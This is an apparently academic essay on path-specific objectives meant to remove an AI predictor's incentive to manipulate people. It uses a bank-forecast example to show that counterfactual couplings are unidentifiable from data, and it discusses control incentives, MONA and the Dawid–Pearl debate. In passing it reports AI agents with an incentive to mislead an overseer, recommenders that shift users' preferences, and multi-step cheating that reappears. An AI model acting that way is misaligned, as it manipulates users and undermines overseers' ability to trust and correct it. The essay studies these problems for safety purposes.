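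Three variables form a chain, in which x₁ affects x₂ and x₂ affects x₃. The two SCMs differ only in the function for x₂. In the first, x₂ equals its noise term u₂ when x₁ is zero or more, and u₂ − 1 when x₁ is negative. If u₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, the second SCM can use −u₂ in place of u₂ − 1 and produce the same distribution, because both are uniform between −1 and 0. Suppose we observe a positive x₁ and an x₂ of 0.2. If x₁ had been negative, x₂ would have been −0.8 in the first SCM and −0.2 in the second.

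The network was a causal normalizing flow, which turns noise into data through invertible functions. Its root-mean-square error on counterfactuals was 0.158 when the data came from the first SCM and 0.583 when they came from the second. Both figures are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. *Position* concludes that the network defaults to the structure of the first SCM whichever one produced the data. An error of 0.583 is plausible for a wrong pairing of noise and outcomes, because using u₂ − 1 where the truth is −u₂ gives an error of about 0.58 in the illustration with uniform noise. In a harder case, where the network simplified two links of the chain in this way, the error doubled.

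The architecture is a likely explanation. Many flows use only functions that increase with the noise. Such a flow can reproduce data from either rule but can represent only the first, because u₂ − 1 increases with u₂ while −u₂ decreases.

The five runs on the second SCM agreed closely with each other and were all wrong about the counterfactuals. Researchers often treat agreement between repeated training runs as a sign of reliability, but it can come from the training method even when the data don't determine the answer.

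The same thing could happen in the bank example. The table shows three ways of building a network for the readers' response, each of which can fit every experiment.

| Network for the readers' response | Score of forecast 1 | Score of forecast 2 | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noise term, and the response never falls as the noise rises | 1.1 | 1.1 | Either forecast |
| A separate noise term for each output | 0.6 | 0.6 | Withhold |
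| One noise term and no restriction on the function | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | Depends on the function learned |

The first network preserves the readers' order, and the second makes their responses independent. Robins and Richardson advised against adopting either assumption just to obtain an answer. An engineer who picks one of these networks because it trains quickly still adopts its assumption, probably without writing it down.

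With the unrestricted network, the starting weights can matter. Suppose the model has one parameter for how often readers buy after forecast 2, and another, r, for how often that response matches their response without a forecast. The fit to the data depends only on the first parameter. Gradient descent changes a parameter only when doing so would improve the fit, so r keeps its random starting value. A real network doesn't separate the two so neatly, and an update that improves the fit may also change how often the two responses match. A penalty on large weights may also pull that rate towards a particular value. The experiment in *Position* doesn't isolate the role of the starting weights, although the small spread between its runs suggests that they mattered little there.

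Several later papers treat the problem as general. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) says that counterfactuals from deep generative models are promising but don't justify causal conclusions without identification. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) points to a further ambiguity within a single model, where two noise values that produce the same observed outcome can produce different counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are identifiable in some narrower classes of model, as *CAFE* (2026) proves for additive noise and *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) proves for certain non-monotone functions. Even then, the data determine the counterfactuals only if the model is assumed to belong to the restricted class.

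*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) observes that many methods for extending a causal network to an SCM leave the choice of counterfactuals unexplained. It proposes that analysts first fix the causal network and then choose the coupling explicitly. This doesn't make the choice correct, but it lets other people see it and object to it.

### A robot that asks what another push would have done

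*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a world model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. After a robot has pushed a block, the model is meant to work out what a different push would have done in the same situation, with the same mass, friction and random disturbances.

Two simple models prove that ordinary records cannot determine the difference between the outcomes two actions would have in the same case. Let U be a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In one model, both actions have the outcome U. In the other, the first action has the outcome U and the second has the outcome −U. Because the bell curve is symmetric, each action produces the same distribution of outcomes in both models, so no experiment can distinguish them. But the difference between the two outcomes is always 0 in the first model and −2U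 in the second.

Suppose higher outcomes are better, and the robot took the first action and got 1.5. The second action would have given 1.5 according to model 1 and −1.5 according to model 2. In both models, switching actions gains nothing on average over many situations. But switching never does harm in model 1, and it makes things worse half the time in model 2. A rule against actions that often do worse than the robot's current plan would therefore allow switching under model 1 but not under model 2.

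One way to try to avoid the problem is to predict the observed outcome plus the average effect of switching. Yang and colleagues show that this method's mean squared error equals the variance of the individual effects, which is 0 and 4 for the two models above.

Their own method fixes the coupling through the network's architecture. The network infers a description of the physical situation from what happened, then passes the same description through a contact graph it generates separately for each action. Keeping the description the same across actions is reasonable for blocks, because a block has the same mass whichever way the robot pushes it. The equivalent for readers of a forecast is less clear.

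Yang and colleagues also add a "round-trip" loss. The model infers the situation from the real outcome and computes what the other action would have done. It then infers the situation again from that imagined outcome and computes what the original action would have done, which should match the real outcome. The loss penalises a model that encodes information about the action in its description of the situation.

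However, both simple models pass this check. Starting from an outcome of 1.5, the first computes 1.5 for the other action, infers that U is 1.5, and returns to 1.5. The second computes −1.5, also infers that U is 1.5, and also returns to 1.5. The round-trip loss is zero for both, so it can't select between them. Yang and colleagues' penalty on connections in the graph might favour the first model, since the action makes no difference there, but the designers would again have built in that preference.

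The method can also train on pairs of simulator runs that start from the same state, use the same random seed and differ only in the action. These pairs do contain a coupling, but the simulator's programmers created it. Yang and colleagues describe how they would test the method in such simulators but don't report results.

### A predictor that weighs many causal models

Instead of committing to one SCM, a predictor could assign a probability to each of many SCMs, update the probabilities as data arrive, and average the objective over them. The prior is the set of probabilities before the data, and the posterior is the set after them. By Bayes' rule,

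P(Model I | data) / P(Model II | data) = [P(Model I) / P(Model II)] × [P(data | Model I) / P(data | Model II)]

Models I and II assign the same probability to every possible set of results, so the last ratio is always 1. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, however much data the predictor collects.

Choosing experiments cleverly makes no difference. Given the same results so far, the predictor would choose the same next experiment whichever model is true, and the two models assign the same probabilities to its possible results. Every factor in the ratio is therefore 1, and so is the product.

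The data can still raise or lower the probabilities of both models by the same factor. Suppose the prior gives 20% to Model I, 10% to Model II and 70% to a third model, in which 80% of readers buy after forecast 2. Experiments show that only half of them buy, which rules out the third model. Model I then rises to about 67% and Model II to about 33%, so Model I is still exactly twice as probable as Model II.

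If only Models I and II remain and Model I has weight p, the average objective is 1 for withholding, 1.1 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + p for forecast 1, and 0.1 × p + 1.1 × (1 − p) = 1.1 − p for forecast 2.

| Weight p on Model I | Withhold | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.05 | Publishes forecast 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Withholds |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.15 | Publishes forecast 1 |

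The system withholds whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, it publishes a forecast determined by its prior. Two systems with p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 would agree about the result of every experiment but still publish opposite forecasts, however many mornings pass. If Model II is true, the system with p = 0.95 expects a score of 1.05 but gets 0.1, and it can never discover the error.

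Priors normally matter less as data accumulate. The bank's archive left open whether the share would rise on 80% of mornings without a forecast or on only 30%. Suppose one observer gives the 30% figure a 1% chance of being right, and another gives it 99%. The bank then withholds its forecast on 20 randomly chosen mornings, and the share rises on 6 of them. This result is about 115,000 times more probable if the 30% figure is right, so both observers now consider that figure more than 99.9% likely. Data cannot bring two observers who disagree about Models I and II to agreement in this way.

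Data can also appear to settle the coupling when the prior settles it. Suppose the predictor assigns equal probability to the bank's readers being professionals or amateurs. Its prior gives Model I a probability of 95% if they are professionals and 5% if they are amateurs. At first p is 0.5 and the system withholds. Then trading records show that the readers are amateurs, p falls to 0.05, and the system publishes forecast 2. The records showed who the readers are, but the link between being an amateur and following Model II came from the prior, and no experiment on the readers' responses could confirm or refute it. To an outside observer, the system would still seem to have learned from evidence how readers respond.

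A natural prior favours simple models, for instance by halving a model's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. If Model I's program is three bits shorter than Model II's, Model I has odds of 8 to 1, p is about 0.89, and the system withholds. If it is four bits shorter, the odds are 16 to 1, p is about 0.94, and the system publishes forecast 1. So one bit of program length can change the decision. That bit could come from the choice of programming language or from how the bank happened to number its forecasts, since swapping the numbers turns Model I into Model II.

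A preference for simplicity might also favour a model simpler than Models I and II, in which readers follow their mood whatever the bank publishes. This model fits the same experiments and gives both forecasts a score of 1.1. If it has weight q and Models I and II share the rest equally, each forecast scores 0.6 + 0.5q on average, so the system publishes once q exceeds 0.8. Scientists have good reasons to prefer simple theories, but they can usually drop one when new results contradict it. Any new result that contradicted this simpler model would also contradict Models I and II.

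### The posterior in the Scientist AI design

Scientist AI, the system Bengio and colleagues propose, is of this kind. Its causal models are programs with a function and noise terms for each variable, and every model has a positive prior probability.

The training target is the posterior, not a path-specific objective. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent manipulation by never rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its published answers, so they don't need to compare a response under one output with an opinion under another. The undetermined coupling would matter only if someone asked the system about two worlds at once or used its causal models to compute a path-specific objective.

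Realizability, one of their requirements, does not rule out the problem. It requires at least one model in the class to give the true distribution of the world. If Model I is true, the predictor will never exclude it, but it will never exclude Model II either.

The other requirement is that the data be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, its information about the causal model must approach all that the observable variables could ever provide. Suppose Models I and II are the only candidates and are equally probable. The predictor then needs one bit of information to know which is true. But the readers' responses, their opinions and the scores have the same distribution under both models, so the observable variables provide zero bits, and any dataset meets the requirement. Observing the readers' mood would help, but Bengio and colleagues list people's thoughts and beliefs among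 the things a predictor can't observe and can at best infer.

They acknowledge that their class includes distinct causal models that cannot be told apart. In their example, one model has an object's mass in kilograms determine its mass in pounds, and the other has the reverse. This ambiguity is harmless because the two models disagree only about what would happen if someone changed one figure without the other, which nobody can do. Models I and II, however, disagree about how people would have reacted to a different forecast, and the system's choice of forecast depends on that reaction.

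For a given prior and dataset, the training objective has a unique minimum at the posterior, so the target is always well defined. Two laboratories with different priors would have different targets. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be "epistemically neutral", meaning that it should not favour a hypothesis because of what would happen if the predictor were deployed. Their example is a preference for short descriptions. A prior that puts 95% on Model I because its program is shorter could satisfy this condition and still determine which forecast the bank publishes.

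The guarantees from Bengio and colleagues also compare the predictor with the posterior, not with the truth. They define a lapse of "epistemic caution" as the predictor being nearly certain when the posterior is not. If the prior puts 99.9% on Model I and the data can't distinguish it from its rivals, the posterior stays at 99.9%, and a predictor that reports this figure counts as cautious. Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior can be mistaken when the prior is bad, and that their convergence result for observable statements covers only those whose truth can be deduced from the data.

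Bengio and colleagues would represent an intervention with an additional "response variable", which records how a variable would respond to each possible value of its causes. For the bank's readers, it would record whether they buy when the bank withholds, when it publishes forecast 1 and when it publishes forecast 2. There are eight possible patterns. In Model I, half of all mornings have the pattern "buy, buy, don't buy" and the other half have the opposite.

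This addition would let the system represent the coupling explicitly and assign it a probability. It would also show how much the experiments leave undetermined. The probabilities of the eight patterns must add up to 1, so seven of them can vary freely. Experiments supply three numbers, the share of readers who buy under each output. The other four would have to come from the prior.

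## Does computing the objective in the AI's own model remove the problem?

An AI that computes its objective in its own causal model doesn't have to wait for data about the coupling, because the model already contains one. This suggests an argument that the identification problem is no concern of the AI's:

1. The objective is a function of the predictor's model.
2. That model is fully specified.
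3. So the objective has a value for every output.
4. So the optimization problem is well-posed.
5. So it doesn't matter whether the objective is identifiable.

Steps 1 to 4 hold for the bank's system. Step 1 holds because the designers choose a default output and the arrows to cut, then compute the score in the model. (It fails for Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle, whose reward comes from real erasures.) Step 2 requires an SCM with a function for every variable and a joint distribution for the noise. Step 3 follows if the model has no loops and the average score is finite. Step 4 holds because the scores in Model I are 1, 1.1 and 0.1, and a finite list of numbers always has a largest member. Two outputs may tie for first place, and an infinite list may have no largest member, but neither problem concerns identifiability.

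Step 5 doesn't follow from the first four steps, which concern a single model. Identifiability concerns whether all the models that fit the data agree on the objective's value. If an exam is marked with the wrong answer key, every candidate still gets a definite mark and one still comes top. Step 5 needs the further premise that the designers want nothing from the objective except its value in whatever model the predictor has.

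### What the designers meant

The designers cut the arrow from response to opinion because they wanted to compare readers who see a forecast with the same readers left alone. If Model II is true of the real readers but the system has learned Model I, the system publishes forecast 1 and computes a score of 1.1, while the comparison the designers intended gives 0.1. The system has maximised its objective correctly, but it has chosen the worst of the three outputs.

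A defender can answer that every planner with a learned model runs this risk. A delivery robot with an outdated map finds the best route on the map, which may not be the best route through the streets, and nobody blames the robot's objective for that. The comparison is partly fair, but the robot eventually runs into a wall that isn't on its map, which shows that the map is wrong. How serious the objection is depends on whether the bank's system could ever get similar evidence of errors in its own model.

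The defender could also say that the designers needed only a score that the system can't raise by changing people's opinions, not a fact about the readers. A rough stand-in for the opinion may be enough for that. This is a better answer, but it shifts the question from the objective's value to the incentive the objective creates.

### Two accurate predictors

Suppose one bank's system has learned Model I and another bank's has learned Model II. Like the two systems with different priors, they agree about every experiment but publish opposite forecasts. Both were instructed to maximise the path-specific effect relative to withholding, but they have different objectives. An auditor can't tell which objective a system has by comparing its predictions with what happens, because both systems will be equally accurate.

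Rubi and Johannes describe uncertainty about whether an oracle trained on historical data will predict the real world or a world without its prediction. That uncertainty is easier to resolve, because watching the deployed oracle could reveal which world it predicts. The auditor of the two banks can see which forecast each bank publishes but can't find out which forecast was the better choice.

The choice can affect real outcomes when the numbers are less symmetrical than in Models I and II. In those models, readers buy on half of all mornings after either forecast, and their opinion always follows their response, so the two banks' records would look alike. In the earlier example with couplings A and B, the system scored a point when the readers' decision matched how the share would have moved without a forecast. If that system has to choose between the two forecasts, under coupling A it will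 choose the one after which the share rises on 80 mornings in 100, and under coupling B the one after which it rises on all 100. A part of the model that the experiments can't check would then determine how often a real share price goes up.

The two banks could also agree to use the same coupling. That would make their systems behave alike, but both could still be wrong.

### Errors that never show up

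Suppose the system's model wrongly estimates that 80% of readers buy after forecast 1. A few weeks of publishing will show that only half of them do, and the system can correct the figure. The data can't correct a wrong coupling in this way, because after forecast 1 the readers' opinion matches their response every morning in both models. The score that anyone could record is therefore 1.1 whichever model is true, and the 0.1 that the designers' comparison would give is never observed.

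Training could even make the error worse. Rubi and Johannes warn that because nobody can verify counterfactual outcomes from outside, training may push an oracle towards models of the counterfactual world that are less accurate but easier to predict. The bank could accidentally create a similar pressure. Raising r, the rate at which the readers' response to forecast 2 matches their response without a forecast, raises the computed score without changing the fit to the data. If engineers train the model both to fit the data and to produce a high score, every update can push r towards 1, and the data can't correct it. The system would end up with a model in which its forecast never changes how readers respond. Engineers can avoid this by training the model only to fit the data, so that the prior and the architecture determine r.

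Pearl (2000) gives the best answer to this objection in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, where he argues that repeated observation can test some counterfactuals. His example is a person who asks whether aspirin made their headache go away. Pearl treats the claim that it did as a prediction about the same person's next headache, which researchers can check by following people through many headaches. This assumes that people's characteristics don't change in the meantime, which Pearl considers testable in principle.

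The same idea works for the bank if readers' moods last from one morning to the next, instead of being new each morning as assumed so far. Suppose that when the bank withholds its forecast two mornings in a row, readers make the same decision both times in 90% of cases. The bank now withholds its forecast one morning and, in a random selection of cases, publishes forecast 1 the next. The two decisions still match in 90% of these cases under Model I but in only 10% under Model II, so the trial distinguishes the models.

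Match rates of 90% would narrow the range of values the objective could take, even if neither model were exactly right. Yesterday's response would differ from today's response to forecast 1 in 10% of cases, and from today's response without a forecast in 10% of cases. The two possible responses today can therefore differ in at most 20% of cases, so forecast 1 scores between 0.9 and 1.1. This rules out Model II, but it doesn't settle whether forecast 1 beats withholding, which scores 1. If moods last only a day, both match rates are 50% and the trial gives no information about the coupling.

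Pearl's answer therefore limits the objection to the part of the readers' response that nobody can predict from earlier behaviour. When a large and changing public reads about new events, that part could be most of the response.

### Removing the incentive without the right value

None of this affects the main purpose of the path-specific objective, which is to remove an incentive. The strongest defence of step 5 is that the removal depends only on the causal graph, so a system with the wrong functions and the wrong coupling is as free of the incentive as one with the right ones.

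To answer this, we need a precise definition of an incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) defines incentives by whether an agent would gain from being able to set a variable to any value. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) objects that this definition includes things the agent can't bring about. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, so by this definition it has an incentive to cause the resignation even if it has no means of doing so.

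Their replacement, the control incentive, considers only changes that the agent's own decision could produce. Later papers call it the instrumental control incentive. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, and pick a variable X and some alternative decision d. Now compute the agent's expected utility if everything happens as it would under the optimal policy, except that X takes the value it would have had under d. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, there is some d and some situation with positive probability in which

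E[utility with X as under d | what the agent observes] ≠ E[utility | what the agent observes]

In the ice cream task, an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way for a reward of 10. If we instead set the person's position to what it would have been had the agent gone the long way, they are still on the path, and the short way earns nothing. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the person's position.

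The left side of this formula is itself a nested counterfactual, as Carey and colleagues note when they relate it to natural indirect effects. So whether an incentive exists can also depend on the coupling. Suppose the bank's designers cut no arrows. If Model I is true and the system publishes forecast 1, giving the readers the opinion they would have had under forecast 2 lowers the score from 1.1 to 0.1, so the system has an incentive to control their opinion. In the simpler model, readers follow their mood whatever the bank publishes, so the same substitution doesn't change the score and there is no incentive. Both models fit all the single-morning experiments, so those experiments can't establish whether the uncut objective creates the incentive.

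The graph gives a more robust test. Carey and colleagues prove that, for a diagram with one decision, at least one model with that graph has a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility variable. A particular model with such a path may still lack the incentive. Without such a path, no model has the incentive, for one of two reasons. If no path leads from the decision to X, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so the two sides of the formula are equal for every setting of the noise. If no path leads from X to a utility variable, replacing the value of X can't change the utility. Neither argument depends on particular functions or probabilities.

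Farquhar and colleagues use this criterion in their Proposition 1, which covers the multi-step setting with a delicate and an ordinary part of the environment. The proof goes as follows:

1. From the moment of decision onwards, delete every arrow that leads into the delicate part from the agent's actions or from the ordinary part.
2. No directed path now leads from the action to the delicate part, so no model with the trimmed graph has an incentive to control it.
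3. By Pearl's definition, the path-specific effect in the original model equals the total effect in a modified model, where the delicate variables keep the values they would have had under the default action.
4. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the original model is therefore optimal for ordinary reward in the modified one, and we have to read its incentives off the trimmed graph.

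Farquhar and colleagues accept that designers will sometimes estimate the delicate variables' default values inaccurately. They claim that their estimation methods still remove the incentive, because each produces a model with no path from the action to the delicate part. The only condition is that the estimate must not depend on anything the action affects.

The bank example bears this out. The table gives the scores computed by four systems, the last of which uses a deliberately crude estimate.

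| What the system assumes about readers | Withhold | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 2 reverses their response (Model I) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Forecast 1 |
| Forecast 1 reverses their response (Model II) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Forecast 2 |
| Neither forecast changes their response | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Either forecast |
| They would always think well of the company without a forecast | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either forecast |

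Each system fixes the opinion it will use for scoring independently of the output it is considering, so no output can raise the score by changing that opinion. This is true even in the last row, where the assumed opinion is wrong half the time. A narrower version of step 5 is therefore true. In every SCM with the same graph, the objective removes the incentive to control the delicate part, whether or not the objective is identifiable.

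But the graph doesn't determine which output the system chooses, and that choice can affect what the designers wanted to protect. Suppose again that Model II is true in the bank example. A system that has learned Model II publishes forecast 2, which leaves every reader's opinion as it would have been without a forecast. A system that has learned Model I publishes forecast 1, which reverses every reader's opinion. Neither system has an incentive to change opinions, but the wrong coupling leads the second to cause the largest side effect possible. Farquhar and colleagues warn of side effects in general and make safety conditional on the delicate part being stable.

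### The two experiments of 2022

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in two simulations. In the ice cream task, they computed a second return that subtracts 11 for pushing the person. This return represents what the designers really want, and the agent never sees it.

| Agent | What it does | Ordinary return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
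| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, since the path was clear. Dividing the 0.53 gap between its two returns by the penalty of 11 implies that this happened in about 5% of runs. The path-specific agent did what its designers wanted without being told that pushing is bad. But the agent's own actions are the only source of randomness in this environment. Each combination of action and position has one result, so experiments would reveal every function and leave no coupling to guess. The incentive disappears in this task when the counterfactual is correct, but the task can't test what happens when it is wrong.

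The second simulation, from earlier work by Krueger and colleagues, does involve chance. Neural networks recommended articles of 10 types to users of 10 types for 2,000 steps. A user's current preferences determined the probability of a click, and the network earned 1 for each click. Clicking made users more loyal, and seeing a topic made all of them slightly fonder of it. Every 10 steps, the training procedure replaced the least successful networks with copies of the most successful ones, which favours networks that make their users predictable.

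Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as legitimate to influence. They changed only the score that decides which networks get copied, computing it with stand-ins for the users' real preferences. Averaged over 100 runs, all three kinds of stand-in they tried slowed preference drift by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy, no appreciable change in loyalty and less than 15% extra training time. The three stand-ins can't all have been exact, so the similar results fit the claim that removing the incentive doesn't require an accurate counterfactual.

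Preferences still drifted under all three, and they drifted somewhat even when a random policy chose the articles. Whatever its incentives, an accurate recommender causes faster drift than a random one because it shows each user the same topics more often. The simulation was designed to be unstable in this way. Real preferences may be more or less stable than simulated ones, and the experiment doesn't show which.

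### When the graph is wrong

The guarantee comes from the learned graph, so it fails if that graph omits a path that matters. Suppose that readers who think well of the company come back to the bank's website, and that the designers add 0.5 to the score when they do. In reality, a forecast affects return visits only by improving readers' opinion. If the learned graph includes this path, cutting the arrows into opinion also removes the 0.5 as a reason to publish an enthusiastic forecast. But if the graph instead has an arrow directly from the forecast to return visits, and none from opinion, cutting the same arrows leaves that reason in place. The system then earns points by changing opinions, although its graph shows no path through opinion.

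*Agent Incentives* (2021), from which Farquhar and colleagues take their definition, makes the general point with pairs of diagrams. Both diagrams in a pair represent the same situation, and both are acceptable under a weaker notion of causality used in older work, but only the one that reflects the full causal structure gives the right incentives.

Designers can often find a missing arrow by experiment, which makes the graph easier to check than the coupling. For example, if they could change readers' opinions while holding the forecast fixed, return visits would change. But experiments can miss an effect that cancels out on average. In Model I, forecast 2 reverses every reader's response, but the share who buy stays at half, so a learner that sees only experimental results could leave out the arrow from forecast to response. Farquhar and colleagues list discovering the graph among the unsolved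 problems of their method, and add that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of argument in *MONA*. They train an agent to maximise only the reward for its present step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. They prove that this agent has a control incentive on the present state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one on all of them. The proof follows from the causal influence diagram and does not require estimating any counterfactual about the environment.

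Its limits are similar too. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. The method ensures that training doesn't reward harmful multi-step plans, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will never carry one out. The experiments in *MONA* also illustrate the missing-path problem. When the overseer's approval depended on what actually happened after the action, multi-step cheating could return. Such approval adds a path from the action through its consequences to the reward, which the theorem's diagram doesn't contain.

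### Is there a fact to get wrong?

The objections to step 5 assumed there is a fact about how the same readers would have responded this morning to a different output. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such facts exist.

Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, pointed out that nobody can observe what would have happened under a treatment that a patient didn't receive, or check assumptions about it, although conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactual arguments unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of a treatment. Somebody deciding whether to take aspirin needs to know how headaches tend to go with it and without it, but not how the two outcomes are paired within one person. Wang and colleagues describe his alternative as keeping causal reasoning entirely within the observable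 world.

On this view, the coupling in Model I is a stipulation, so it can't be mistaken and later evidence can't correct it. The designers who wanted the real answer were asking for something that doesn't exist. Step 5 would then be true in a sense, because there would be nothing left to identify.

But Dawid also endorsed what he called Jeffreys's Law, the principle that models no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. Models I and II lead to opposite forecasts. Someone who accepts the principle has good reason to reject the objective altogether, because it lets an arbitrary stipulation decide what people read.

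Dawid's position doesn't count against every objective in this field. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he complains that people use "counterfactual" for what are really hypotheticals, citing a conference on "counterfactual prediction". Scoring a forecast against the share's movement on mornings when the bank withholds the forecast requires only a hypothetical in his sense. He also admits there that he hasn't managed to escape counterfactuals entirely, which annoys him.

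Pearl replied that counterfactuals carry the same empirical content as scientific laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once. In his account, the noise in a causal model stands for real conditions, such as a patient's biological and psychological state before and after treatment. The mechanism and these conditions together determine the response to each treatment, and randomness reflects our ignorance of the conditions. On this view, the readers' mood is a real state that nobody has recorded. There is a fact about whether forecast 1 would reverse their response, and a system that has learned the wrong model is mistaken about them.

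Step 5 is false on this view, given Pearl's response to Jeffreys's Law. He takes the law, stated carefully, to be the requirement of identifiability, and he accepts it as a restriction on the questions we ask, not on the models we use. By this standard, a researcher may use either Model I or Model II but shouldn't ask for the score of forecast 2 when the available data can't determine it. The bank's system violates this restriction because it requests that score every morning.

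Pearl also argued to Dawid that an untested assumption is harmless if the conclusion that depends on it has no practical consequences, and that any consequences it does have will test the assumption. The bank's objective seems to fit neither case. The coupling has a practical consequence, since it determines which forecast people read, but if moods change daily, nothing the readers do afterwards reveals whether the choice was right. Pearl could dismiss the difference because nobody can ever detect it, but that is hard to accept if the difference is whether a forecast reversed each reader's opinion or left it alone. People who object to manipulation object to what it does to individuals, even when the averages stay the same.

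Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that a model should contain only variables that stand for something real, and he argues that adding such variables can't always make a model deterministic, even in a deterministic world. Suppose the finest possible description of what moves a reader has three values, each of which leads to a different response. If a researcher records only whether the first value holds, the response looks random when it doesn't. To remove the randomness, the researcher would need another variable that separates the second value from the third. But a causal model must allow any combination of its variables' values, so the new variable would also split the first value in two, which is impossible because the description was already the finest possible.

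Unlike Dawid, Beckers concludes that counterfactuals still have definite probabilities in such models. If a model includes every real cause and some randomness remains, he treats the outcomes under different settings as independent. He bases this on the argument that any other coupling would imply a connection with no basis in reality, not on empirical evidence. For the bank, both forecasts would then score 0.6, and the system would withhold.

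This would fix the coupling without data, but only for models that include every cause. Beckers says people can establish that a model does this for computer programs, including AI systems, because they built them. That reason doesn't apply to the readers, whom nobody built. If a mood or a lasting temperament affects how they respond to every output, a model without it is incomplete, and the score of 0.6 may be wrong.

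## Objectives that avoid or limit the dependence on unidentified values

Designers who can't learn how readers' responses to different outputs are related have several options. They can replace the objective with one that doesn't depend on this relationship, or deliver the forecast in a way that lets them observe the missing combination. They can also assume enough about the readers to determine the score, or accept a range of possible scores and choose cautiously. Some of these methods would lead the bank's system to publish the forecast, and others would lead it to withhold it.

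### Drawing the opinion at random

The path-specific objective compares readers' response to a forecast with the opinion the same readers would have formed without one. As a simple substitute, designers can draw the opinion at random from those readers form on mornings without a forecast. Experiments can provide the distributions of these opinions and of responses to each forecast. Since the draw is independent of the response, the designers can multiply the two probabilities to get the joint probability.

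In both Model I and Model II, readers buy half the time after either forecast, and the drawn opinion is good half the time. The readers' response therefore matches the opinion with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so each forecast scores 0.6. Withholding scores 0.5, because the readers' response is now compared with an opinion from another morning. The system therefore publishes one of the forecasts, but the objective doesn't favor either one.

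Withholding scores 1 on the original objective in both models, because readers' opinion always copies their response. The substitute is therefore a different objective, not an estimate of the original. If the system tosses a coin to choose between the forecasts, it averages 0.6 on the original objective, less than the 1 it would score by withholding.

Farquhar and colleagues make this substitution themselves when they move from defining their objective to computing it. Instead of reusing the noise, they replace the delicate state with an estimate based only on what was known at the moment of decision. They suggest three ways to obtain it:

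- A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a default policy and samples the delicate state from the result.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, without simulating any policy.
- A fixed state assumes that the delicate state stays as it is.

They describe the state baseline and the fixed state as heuristics. In their recommender simulation, the policy baseline was to show users random articles. The state baseline assumed that users grew slightly fonder of their favourite topic at each step, and the fixed state used their initial preferences. The policy baseline reduced preference drift slightly more than the other two.

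If readers' moods are new each morning, all three methods give the bank's system the same scores as the random draw. If moods last, the scores differ. Suppose again that readers make the same decision on 90% of consecutive mornings without a forecast, and that the bank withheld its forecast yesterday. If Model I is true, the scores are as follows.

| Opinion used for scoring | Withhold | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
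|---|---|---|---|
| The one these readers would have formed today without a forecast | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Yesterday's opinion (fixed state) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A draw from the opinions that usually follow yesterday's (policy baseline) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

Experiments can supply every figure in the last two rows, because the bank recorded yesterday's opinion before it made today's decision. Both methods choose forecast 1, as the original objective does. The fixed state gives scores closer to the original ones than the policy baseline does, because only the real mood can differ from yesterday's, whereas with the policy baseline the simulated mood can differ too. Designers lose less by replacing the original objective when they know more about readers before the decision.

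### What the random draw measures

Medical statisticians use the same technique when a treatment affects a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins (2014) described effects in which researchers draw the value of each patient's mediator at random from its distribution under a given treatment, among patients with the same recorded characteristics. These characteristics correspond to the state at the moment of decision in Farquhar and colleagues' method.

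Miles (2023) objected that these randomised interventional effects can differ from zero even if the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Suppose that 50 of the bank's readers are newcomers, who think well of the company only after a forecast but never visit its website. The other 50 are regulars, who would visit if they thought well of the company but never think well of it. A forecast therefore causes no visits. But if researchers give each reader an opinion drawn at random from those the whole group holds after a forecast, half the regulars receive a good opinion, and 25 of them visit. The calculated effect through opinion is then 25 visits, although no real reader is affected in this way. The bank could prevent this error by drawing opinions separately for newcomers and regulars, but only if it knows which readers are which.

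Díaz (2023) proposed "recanting twins" to avoid this fault. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. A twin is an independent draw from the distribution of the recanting witness under one of the treatments. To measure the effect along the path from response to score that bypasses opinion, the calculation bases opinion on the twin's response throughout. It then changes the readers' own response from what it would be without a forecast to what it would be with one. If the path carries no effect for anybody, this change makes no difference, so the measured effect is zero.

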